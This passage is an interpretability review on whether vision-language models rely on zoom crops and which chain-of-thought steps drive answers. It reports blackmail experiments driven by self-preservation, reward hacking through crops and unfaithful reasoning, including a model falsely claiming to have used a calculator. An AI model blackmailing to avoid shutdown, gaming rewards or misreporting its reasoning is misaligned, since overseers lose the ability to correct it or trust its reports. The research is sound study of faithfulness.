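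These studies examined attention only in vision-language models with open weights, most of which had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Outside researchers can usually test only the answers of large commercial models. Basavaraj and Chandel tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash this way on 500 of their questions, and its accuracy fell from 96.8% with a correct document to 60.2% with a false one. A stronger model can therefore fail in the same way, but these results can't show whether its attention would have helped predict the errors.

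## Whether models use the image regions they zoom in on

When a model asks for enlarged crops while it reasons, the log shows where it zoomed in, but not whether the crops affected its answer. Researchers who run the cropping software can test this by sending back a different picture and checking whether the answer changes.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, give an example from DeepEyes, an open model with about 7 billion parameters that was trained to zoom in on images. The model had to say whether a glove in a photograph was made of rubber, cotton, Kevlar or leather. It wrote that the glove looked flexible, that rubber is common for handling food, and that it would zoom in to confirm. It then output the coordinates of a rectangle. Normally the software would enlarge that part of the photograph and add it to the model's input, but in this run the researchers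 made the software return random coloured dots instead. DeepEyes then wrote that the glove was blue with a smooth, pliable texture, and answered "rubber".

The model still had the original photograph, so it may have taken the colour and texture from there, or guessed them from the scene. If the crop had been real, a reader would probably have assumed the same sentences described it.

### Wrong crops and wrong words

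In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran such substitutions on DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, another zooming model of similar size. They used V*, a set of 191 questions about small objects in large photographs, and HR-Bench, which has 4K and 8K images.

They took the runs in which a model had zoomed in and made it answer again after one of two changes. For the wrong crops, they randomly moved and resized the rectangle until it barely overlapped the original, without changing the model's text. For the wrong words, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert a mistake into the text, a technique borrowed from research on text-only reasoning. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

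| Model and benchmark | Accuracy before | Wrong crops | Errors in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, V* | 89.00% | −1.05 | −13.09 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 4K | 76.25% | −0.75 | −13.25 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 8K | 70.75% | +0.12 | −9.00 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, V* | 87.43% | −1.64 | −8.20 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 4K | 76.06% | −0.14 | −4.51 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 8K | 73.72% | −0.55 | −3.16 |

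All the changes from text errors were statistically significant, and none of those from wrong crops were. Replacing the crops with random noise changed accuracy by less than 1 point. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for models that reason with hidden vectors instead of crops.

The changes to the text were stronger than the changes to the crops. GPT-4o's mistake always pointed to one of the wrong options, for example by calling a green cart black, while a wrong crop removes evidence without favouring another answer. So we can't tell from the table how much more the text matters than the crops, but it does show that these models rarely needed the crops to answer these questions.

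### What the training rewarded

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the crops contained the answer by giving them to GPT-4o without the rest of the picture. On V*, GPT-4o could answer correctly from 59% of DeepEyes's sets of crops and 41% of Pixel-Reasoner's. Pixel-Reasoner itself had answered 87% of the questions correctly, so in at least 46% of its runs it gave the right answer after crops that were not enough for GPT-4o.

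The researchers blame the reward used in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. They say these models earned reward for including a crop, whatever it showed, so a model could answer from its text and still earn the reward.

Their remedy is to reward the content of the crops:

reward = accuracy + format + 0.5 × sufficiency × compactness

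Sufficiency is 1 if a separate model can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. Compactness is the average amount of image cropped across several attempts at the same question, divided by the amount cropped in the attempt being scored, and is capped at 2. A sufficient crop of half the average size earns a bonus of 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1. An insufficient crop earns no bonus, however small.

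To test their explanation, they trained the same starting model with four different rewards and measured its crops on V*.

| Reward | Crops sufficient to answer | Total cropped area, as a share of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format only | 28.8% | 15% |
| With a reward for zooming | 7.9% | 8% |
| With sufficiency | 58.1% | 199% |
| With sufficiency and compactness | 75.9% | 4% |

The reward for zooming made the crops much worse, as the explanation predicts. But the crops were also poor when training rewarded only accuracy and format, so the lack of a reward for the crops' content may be the larger problem. With a reward for sufficiency alone, the model typically made two crops that each covered the entire picture.

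The full remedy raised accuracy on V* to 91.1%, compared with 85.9% for Pixel-Reasoner on all questions. Wrong crops lowered the new model's accuracy by 3.66 points on V*, a statistically significant drop, and by 0.63 and 1.66 points on the two versions of HR-Bench, which could be chance. The new model usually zoomed in on the right evidence, which made its log much more convincing. But its answers depended on the crops only slightly more than before, and it could answer almost as well without the right ones.

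### Details too small to see at first

The results differ when the questions are harder. For *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 questions about crowded street views, documents, bookshelves and maps. In 99% of them, the region containing the answer covers at most 1% of the image. The researchers let GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose where to zoom, then altered what the zoom software returned.

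| What the model received | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No zoom tool | 14.33% | 16.33% |
| The crops it requested | 31.22% | 56.00% |
| Black crops | 8.33% | 12.00% |
| Blurred crops | 11.33% | 14.00% |
| Crops reduced to a coarse mosaic | 12.67% | 17.33% |
| Random crops | 23.67% | 25.67% |
| Random crops that avoid the target | 10.33% | 13.33% |

Black and blurred crops removed the whole gain from zooming. Random crops still added about 9 points for both models, probably because some contained the target by luck. When the researchers made sure the random crops excluded the target, both models did worse than with no tool. Each control was run only once, so differences of 2 or 3 points may be chance, but the drop from 56% to 12% is too large to be chance. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may depend on their crops more or less than these did.

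### Gains with and without the tool

A model's score can also rise during zoom training for reasons unrelated to zooming. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained two models with a zoom tool and rewarded only correct answers. Qwen2.5-VL had no previous training with the tool, and Qwen3-VL did. The researchers tested each model with and without the tool at 21 points in training, and split the change in its score into two parts:

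change with the tool = change without the tool + change in the tool's advantage

Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 62% with the tool and from 48% to 58% without it. The model would gain 10 of those 12 points even when it can't zoom, and the tool's advantage would grow from 2 points to 4.

Ma and colleagues added up the size of each part over all of training, ignoring plus and minus signs. The tool's part made up 30% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL's advantage from the tool shrank as the model got better at answering without the tool, so the 22% is not a share of the improvement.

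They then repeated the training without the tool. Tested without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% after this training, compared with 63.6% after zoom training. Qwen3-VL scored 67.8%, compared with 68.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice on the questions. A higher score after zoom training is weak evidence that a model has learned to use its crops.

Zooming did correct some answers. In 269 cases across both models at the end of training, the model was wrong without the tool and right after zooming. Human reviewers and Gemini 3 Pro agreed that the zoom had helped in the way a person would expect in 93% of Qwen3-VL's cases but only 63% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

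### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the benchmark questions. Chen and colleagues also gave the same commercial models black crops on V*. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 97% to 84%, a loss of 13 points, compared with 44 on VisualNeedle. The model and the corruption were the same, so the questions must explain the difference. A crop can add less on V* because a model can often answer from its first view of the picture.

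In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a perfectly placed crop improves accuracy. On V*, two Qwen models that received the photographs at full resolution answered 79% to 84% of questions correctly without zooming. Adding a crop of the right region raised this by 11 to 15 percentage points, even though the crop contained no new pixels.

A model can have a detail in its input and fail to read it. Ge and colleagues shrank the first view to about a seventeenth of the original pixels and collected the errors that a proper zoom corrected. Enlarging the pixels the model had already received, which adds no detail, corrected 47% to 73% of these errors, while enlarging a random region corrected 1% to 3%. In one case, a patch of purple was visible in the small view, but the model named the colour only when the same pixels were spread over more tokens. So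 even when a person can see the answer in the original picture, the model may still have needed to zoom.

Training matters too. Wang and colleagues gave random crops to six open models on the same V* questions. Their scores for DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner differ from Liu and colleagues' because the setups were different. For the last column, Wang and colleagues made models answer once they had used up their 12 zoom requests.

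| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | not tested |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | not tested |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 73.0% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 36.6% |

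Thyme averaged only 0.1 zooms per question, so its result is little evidence about whether models use their crops. The comparison between DeepEyes and Mini-o3 is more useful. Both started from the same version of Qwen2.5-VL, so their later training must have made one insensitive to its crops and the other very sensitive to them. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that rewarding only the final answer leads models to zoom without using the result, or to keep zooming aimlessly. Testing this would require training runs that differ only in the reward.

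The large drops in the table overstate how much the models relied on their crops. Zooming added 6.9 points to the larger Qwen3-VL's accuracy, but random crops lowered it by 60.7 points. The model often identified the crop as wrong and zoomed again, and on 59% of questions it reached the limit without answering. When the researchers forced an answer, accuracy recovered to 73.0%, still 11 points below the model's score without the tool. The wrong crops apparently both misled the model and left out evidence.

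The kind of corruption affects this reaction. Black crops lowered the same model's accuracy only to 61.8%, without any forced answers. In one run, the model treated the black crop as a technical fault and went back to the original photograph. Liu and colleagues kept the rest of each run fixed, which limited such reactions.

Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of a single crop before the model could react. They took the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong one, and compared this gap after a real crop and after a random one:

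contribution of the crop = gap after the real crop − gap after a random crop

For DeepEyes, the gap grew by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a random one, so most of the increase came from zooming at all, and the content of the crop contributed only 0.053. For the larger Qwen3-VL, the content contributed an average of 0.198. This contribution was close to zero when the model was already nearly certain of the correct answer and 0.55 otherwise, so how much the same model relies on a crop can vary widely from one crop to the next.

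### What a crop log proves

A crop log shows that the model received certain pixels, but not that it read them correctly. In VisualNeedle, GPT-5.4 received at least one crop containing the whole target in 77% of runs but answered correctly in only 31% of runs, so in at least 46% it received the whole target and still answered incorrectly. Some of those crops may have been so large that the target was still tiny.

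Ma and colleagues examined 99 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong both with and without zooming. In 52 cases, the model had cropped the wrong part of the image. In 37, the crop contained enough for a person to answer. A reader can detect the first kind of error from the log, but the log of the second kind looks just like that of a success.

A substitution test, which gives the model a wrong crop, adds evidence about whether its answer depends on what the crop shows. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the real crop for that question, though it may still have used it as confirmation. If the answer changes, the model may have lost evidence it needed, or the wrong crop may have confused it. Comparing the model's score on this test with its score without a tool, as Chen et al. and Wang et al. did, helps distinguish these explanations.

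A more direct test would return a crop of the right object with one detail changed, such as a purple glove in place of a blue one. The crop would look normal, so the model would have less reason to ask again. If its answer changed from "blue" to "purple", it must have used the colour in the crop. Vo and colleagues altered whole pictures in this way when they added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, but the crop experiments here only removed or misplaced the evidence.

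## Whether attention and attribution show which reasoning steps matter

A chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Unlike a photograph that a model zooms in on, this text doesn't exist until the model writes it. Each word then becomes input for the next one, so researchers can ask which earlier sentences the model attended to or was sensitive to, as they would with any other input.

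Identifying which steps matter is also difficult because a sentence can matter in two ways. The model may use information from it later, such as a number it calculated twenty sentences earlier. The sentence can also steer what the model writes next. For example, "Let me try another method" contains no facts but can lead to a different answer, and the model may never attend to that sentence again after switching methods.

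Some reasoning steps have no effect on the model's answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that a model's answer often becomes stable in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and that later steps don't change the answer's probability. Stopping at that step shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible loss in performance.

A sentence that matters to the answer may still not describe the computation. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare a model to a program that writes out the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42). The program needs the first five numbers to get the sixth, but they don't reveal the rule, which gives the sixth as 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. The program could also add 10 to each number when writing it and subtract 10 when reading it. The final answer would be the same,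 but a reader would misunderstand every step. Showing which steps matter is therefore still localization evidence.

### Resampling a sentence

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used three measures of how important each sentence is in a model's reasoning. The study tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on ten difficult math problems, each of which the model solved 25% to 75% of the time. It analyzed one correct and one incorrect attempt at each problem, and the attempts averaged 144 sentences.

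Earlier researchers often interrupted a model after a sentence and forced it to answer. This underestimates how much plans matter, because a good plan doesn't help a model that has to answer before carrying it out. Bogdan and colleagues instead had the model finish its reasoning 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compared the final answers.

The model sometimes writes nearly the same sentence again, and such a run says little about what the sentence contributed. The researchers therefore counted only the runs in which the new sentence had a different meaning, as judged by a separate model that scores similarity. They then calculated

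importance = Σ p′(a) × ln(p′(a) / p(a))

where p(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a when the sentence is present, and p′(a) is the share when a different sentence takes its place. The importance is zero if the two sets of answers have the same distribution. In this invented example, the model answers either 19 or 20:

| Runs | Number of runs | Answer 19 | Answer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence kept | 100 | 80 | 20 |
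| New sentence, similar meaning | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| New sentence, different meaning | 60 | 18 | 42 |

After the original sentence, 80% of runs end in 19, compared with 30% after a different one. The original sentence's importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or 0.58. Counting all 100 rewritten runs would lower it to 0.22.

One of the real problems asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model multiplied five digits by four and got 20, overlooking that the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. The proportion of runs that ended correctly fell steadily until sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal first. That sentence raised the proportion sharply, and the model found the right answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer immediately after that sentence would not have shown its importance.

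Across all the attempts, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt were more important than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. But when the researchers made the model answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. A calculation can determine the answer and still have little importance under resampling if the model would have done it anyway after choosing the plan.

Resampling can also measure how one sentence affects another. In a problem about page numbers, the result "187 − 98 = 89" raised by 0.24 the probability that the model would later remark on how large the difference was. That remark raised by 0.32 the probability that the model would go through each step again.

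### Heads that return to the same sentences

For their second measure, Bogdan and colleagues calculated how much attention each sentence received from later sentences, leaving out its close neighbours. Some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated on a few sentences, and these were largely the same from head to head. They were mostly plans, expressions of doubt and checks, while calculations received little attention.

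To test whether receiver heads matter, the researchers removed 512 of the model's 1,920 heads and measured its accuracy on 32 problems. Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 27.7% when they removed the strongest receiver heads, and to 37.3% when they removed other heads from the same layers. The gap was smaller when they removed 256 heads, with accuracy at 48.8% for receiver heads and 52.7% for the others. Receiver heads therefore seem somewhat more important than other heads, but this doesn't show that they matter because of the sentences they attend to.

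*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) compares attention with human judgement. In each of 100 stories, three PhD students marked the sentences that were sufficient to answer a question about it. In 89% of cases, the three sentences that received the most attention while the model reasoned and answered included the marked ones. The paper takes this as a sign that the model concentrates on the decisive evidence. But like the comparison with human maps in visual question answering, this measures only plausibility.

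*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* reports that the text a model attended to most had no effect on its behaviour. Researchers gave a 4-billion-parameter model a software tool that never worked. After at least five failed attempts, they inserted a message and recorded whether the model eventually gave up. Some of the messages reassured the model that the failure was not its fault and that it could stop.

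| Message | Attention to the message | Model gave up |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 0.25 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 0.30 | 12% |
| Reassuring, first person | 0.43 | 36% |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 0.47 | 14% |
| Reassuring, first person, words shuffled | 0.55 | 8% |

Only one message had a clear effect, and the shuffled message contained the same words, so length and vocabulary can't explain the difference. The researchers think attention followed how surprising the wording was. These messages came from outside the model's reasoning, so the result is a reason for caution about attention in general but doesn't test receiver heads.

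### Blocking attention to a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues' third measure is an intervention. They kept the text the same, blocked attention to one sentence in every head and layer, and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. This is meant to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling also captures effects that pass through the sentences between them.

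In the binary-digit problem, the model considered in sentence 12 whether a leading zero might affect its first answer. Attribution by blocking that sentence showed a strong effect on sentence 43, where the model stated the conflicting answer of 19, and on sentence 66, where it resolved the earlier doubt by suggesting that leading zeros don't count.

The table shows how well the three measures agree, using rank correlations averaged over the 20 attempts.

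| Measures compared | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver-head attention and blocking | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Blocking and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Blocking and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement between blocking and resampling substantial, because the two measure partly different effects and resampling is noisy. The correlations were positive in nearly every attempt, so they are unlikely to be chance, but they are too weak for one measure to replace another. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.22 would mean that two measures agree on which of two sentences matters more about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Attention and resampling also disagree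 about checks, a type of sentence that receives a lot of attention but has low importance under resampling.

A sentence's position affects its attention score. Attention from later text is spread over more preceding sentences, which lowers the scores of late sentences. But models also attend more to recent text, and a late sentence has only nearby successors, which raises its score. The researchers see no reason why these effects should cancel, although exploratory checks gave no sign that the effects had invalidated the findings.

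Like many ablations, blocking attention gives the model unfamiliar input, which may cause some of the change in its output. Resampling avoids this problem because the model writes every continuation itself, but the estimate of a step's importance becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten of the new sentences differ in meaning from the original.

### Ideas that come back

A model may also restate an idea a few sentences after a researcher removes it. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the text. They counted the attempts this took and measured how removing the idea affected the outcome.

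They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The model learns that an executive plans to wipe it and that he is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 attempts in which the model decided on blackmail. Some included sentences that read like a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

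The model's statements about survival disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them, and removing them hardly changed how often it chose blackmail. Planning sentences had a larger effect. Before the researchers removed restatements, every type of sentence had seemed about equally important. Macar and colleagues describe the finding about survival statements as a null result. These statements did not drive the model's decision, though the model could still have something like a survival motive in its internal values.

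They also tested how much unfamiliar text distorts such experiments. Inserting sentences they had written themselves, such as ones expressing doubt about blackmail, usually changed the outcome little. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had written in the same context had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. An edit may therefore have no effect only because the model would never have written the inserted sentence.

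### Attribution within a fixed text

Resampling every sentence of a 144-sentence attempt 100 times takes 14,400 continuations. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose a cheaper method called AttriCoT, which analyses one fixed text. It removes one sentence at a time from the question or the reasoning, runs the model once over what remains, and records the probability of each later sentence. It then fits a linear model:

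average log-probability per token of sentence t = constant + Σ effect of s on t × (1 if s is present, 0 if not)

The sum covers every sentence s before t. The number of runs grows linearly with the number of sentences, and the model doesn't have to generate any new text.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on four reasoning models and five datasets. They removed the sentences that each method ranked highest, up to a fifth of the preceding text, and measured how much less likely the later sentences became. The table gives the results for GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Higher scores are better.

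| Method | DeepSeek Llama 8B | DeepSeek Qwen 14B | DeepSeek Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Bogdan and colleagues' blocking method, adapted | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Asking a language model, best result | 136 | 154 | 62 | 72 |
| Changing attention in one layer, best result | 107 | 111 | 66 | 58 |

AttriCoT also came first in nearly all tests on the other datasets. Part of this advantage is built in, because the test removes sentences and measures log-probability, which is almost exactly how AttriCoT computes its scores. The last row comes from an experimental shortcut that changes attention in a single layer, so it doesn't show how well attention from the whole model would perform.

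Because AttriCoT keeps the text fixed, it also can't measure steering. If it removes sentence 13 of the binary-digit problem, it measures how much less likely the original sentence 14 becomes. It doesn't let the model continue with its first method and answer 20.

### What a reader can tell from the text

If a reader could recognise the important steps, none of these measurements would be necessary. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared readers' judgements with measured importance. They defined a step's importance as its advantage:

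advantage = probability of the original answer after the step − probability before it

In the invented example above, the advantage is 80% − 50%, or 30 percentage points. Unlike Bogdan and colleagues' formula, it shows whether a step made the answer more or less likely. But a step that the model would write in every run has an advantage of zero, even if the answer logically depends on it.

In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. Although the two remarks look equally important, the first didn't change the probability of the final answer, while the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%.

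In the main experiment, Du and colleagues had small Qwen3 models answer 180 mathematics problems ten times each, then generated 50 continuations from each step. They called a step consequential if it probably changed the chance of the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps were consequential in the smallest model with extended thinking turned off. The researchers then asked other language models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to judge each step's importance from the text.

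They scored the judges with a measure on which random guessing gets about 0.02. A perfect judge would get only roughly 0.6 because the importance estimates are noisy. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of what was possible. Training helped mainly for wrong answers, where scores reached 0.28 to 0.30, compared with 0.065 to 0.10 for correct answers. Wrong answers may be easier partly because the decisive step is often the last one, where the model suddenly states a wrong result.

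In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) report that a model's internal values contain more information about which reasoning steps matter than its text does. They tested several ways of ranking the steps by removing as many steps as possible while the model could still reach the right answer. A better ranking should leave fewer steps. On one set of mathematics problems, ranking by gradients left 23% to 28% of the steps, depending on the model, and a random order left 24% to 32%. Gradients were only slightly better than random, and for one of the five models slightly worse. A ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the text, did worse than random, leaving 32% to 41%.

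The researchers also trained classifiers on the model's internal values at each step. These distinguished important steps from removable ones with at least 80% accuracy, compared with at most 60% for Gemini and 50% for guessing. Because the labels came from the gradient method, they may have favoured classifiers with access to the model's internals, although the researchers also ran a control with other labels.

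### Influences the text leaves out

A reader also can't judge the importance of something the text never mentions. Researchers usually study this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B, and checking whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint in cases where it changes the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of such cases, compared with 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in an earlier study. These rates are approximate because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

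Attribution inside the model can reveal an influence that its written reasoning leaves out. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 3.5 a difficult calculation with an incorrect suggested answer and asked it to check the result. The model wrote out steps that appeared to confirm the answer, but an attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggestion. When no answer was suggested, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but the graph showed that it had guessed.

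Suppose the last step of a calculation is to multiply by 5, and the user suggests that the answer is 4. A model working backwards would write 0.8 for the previous step, because 5 × 0.8 = 4. In the written reasoning, 0.8 comes first and seems to lead to 4. An attribution graph can show that the suggested 4 produced the 0.8. An attention map would be less useful, because a model that honestly compared its own result with the suggestion would also attend to the suggestion. Changing the suggested answer would test this directly, because the result of a genuine calculation would stay the same.

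A hint can also work through many small changes. Macar and colleagues chose 40 multiple-choice questions on which a professor's hint made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they found an attempt that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They put the first sentence of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on. From each point, they had the model finish the response 100 times.

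The more of the reasoning Macar and colleagues moved into a prompt without the hint, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that it reconsidered less. The researchers call this nudged reasoning.

Sentence-level attribution can miss an influence that is spread across many sentences. Suppose each of 20 sentences raises the odds of the hinted answer by 10%. If the answer's probability starts at 10%, one sentence raises it to about 11%, a change too small to detect reliably with 100 runs. All 20 together raise it to about 43%.

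The same approach can trace a bias that isn't explicit in any sentence. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job candidate, using résumés that were identical except for the name. They ran each version 500 times, grouped similar sentences, and measured each group's effect on the decision. Calling the candidate overqualified, for example, made rejection more likely. Differences in which sentences the model wrote accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black women and white men, although the statistical test was significant for only five of the eight résumés.

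Du and colleagues' results with hints seem to conflict with this, but much of the difference comes from the prompts. Du and colleagues asked a small Qwen3 model to judge 100 moral dilemmas. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% with a hint. The hint stayed in the prompt, so the model was often nearly certain of its answer before it wrote anything, and the reasoning could add little. Macar and colleagues removed the hint, so any remaining influence had to come through the text. A sentence that can influence the answer without the hint can therefore make no difference while the hint is present.

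### Whether an unmentioned hint makes the reasoning unfaithful

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that about a quarter of the papers it reviewed explicitly treat chains of thought as a way to interpret a model. It recommends checking the chains of thought with causal tests first. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) accept that such tests are useful but reject the conclusion that reasoning is unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint. They argue that any short explanation of a large computation must omit something, so the reasoning may be incomplete without being false.

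Their main evidence comes from separating two paths by which a hint can affect the answer. The direct effect is the change when the question contains the hint but the reasoning comes from a run without it. The indirect effect is the change when the question has no hint but the reasoning comes from a run with it. An invented example:

| Question | Reasoning | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
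| Without hint | Written without hint | 0.10 |
| With hint | Written without hint | 0.25 |
| Without hint | Written with hint | 0.40 |

Here the direct effect is 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.30. With a professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models and all three datasets they tested, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The size of this effect relative to the direct effect varied. When the hint stated the answer in the question's metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, which fits the view that the model wrote its reasons to suit an answer it already had.

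They also sampled up to 128 responses per question. For Gemma 3 with a professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the hint was close to 0.9, which they take as a sign that the omissions come from limited space. But this chance can only rise with more attempts. If each response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 responses would be enough to reach 0.89, even though most responses would leave it out. Their better argument is that more attempts hardly helped the small models with the other kinds of hint, so what a model can report seems to depend on the hint.

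The automatic judge that checked for mentions of the hint was also poor. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two other tests of faithfulness on responses that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions. The indirect effect therefore supports their claim that reasoning can influence an answer without mentioning the hint behind it. Even if the omission makes the reasoning incomplete rather than unfaithful, a reader still won't learn from the text whether a hint influenced the answer.
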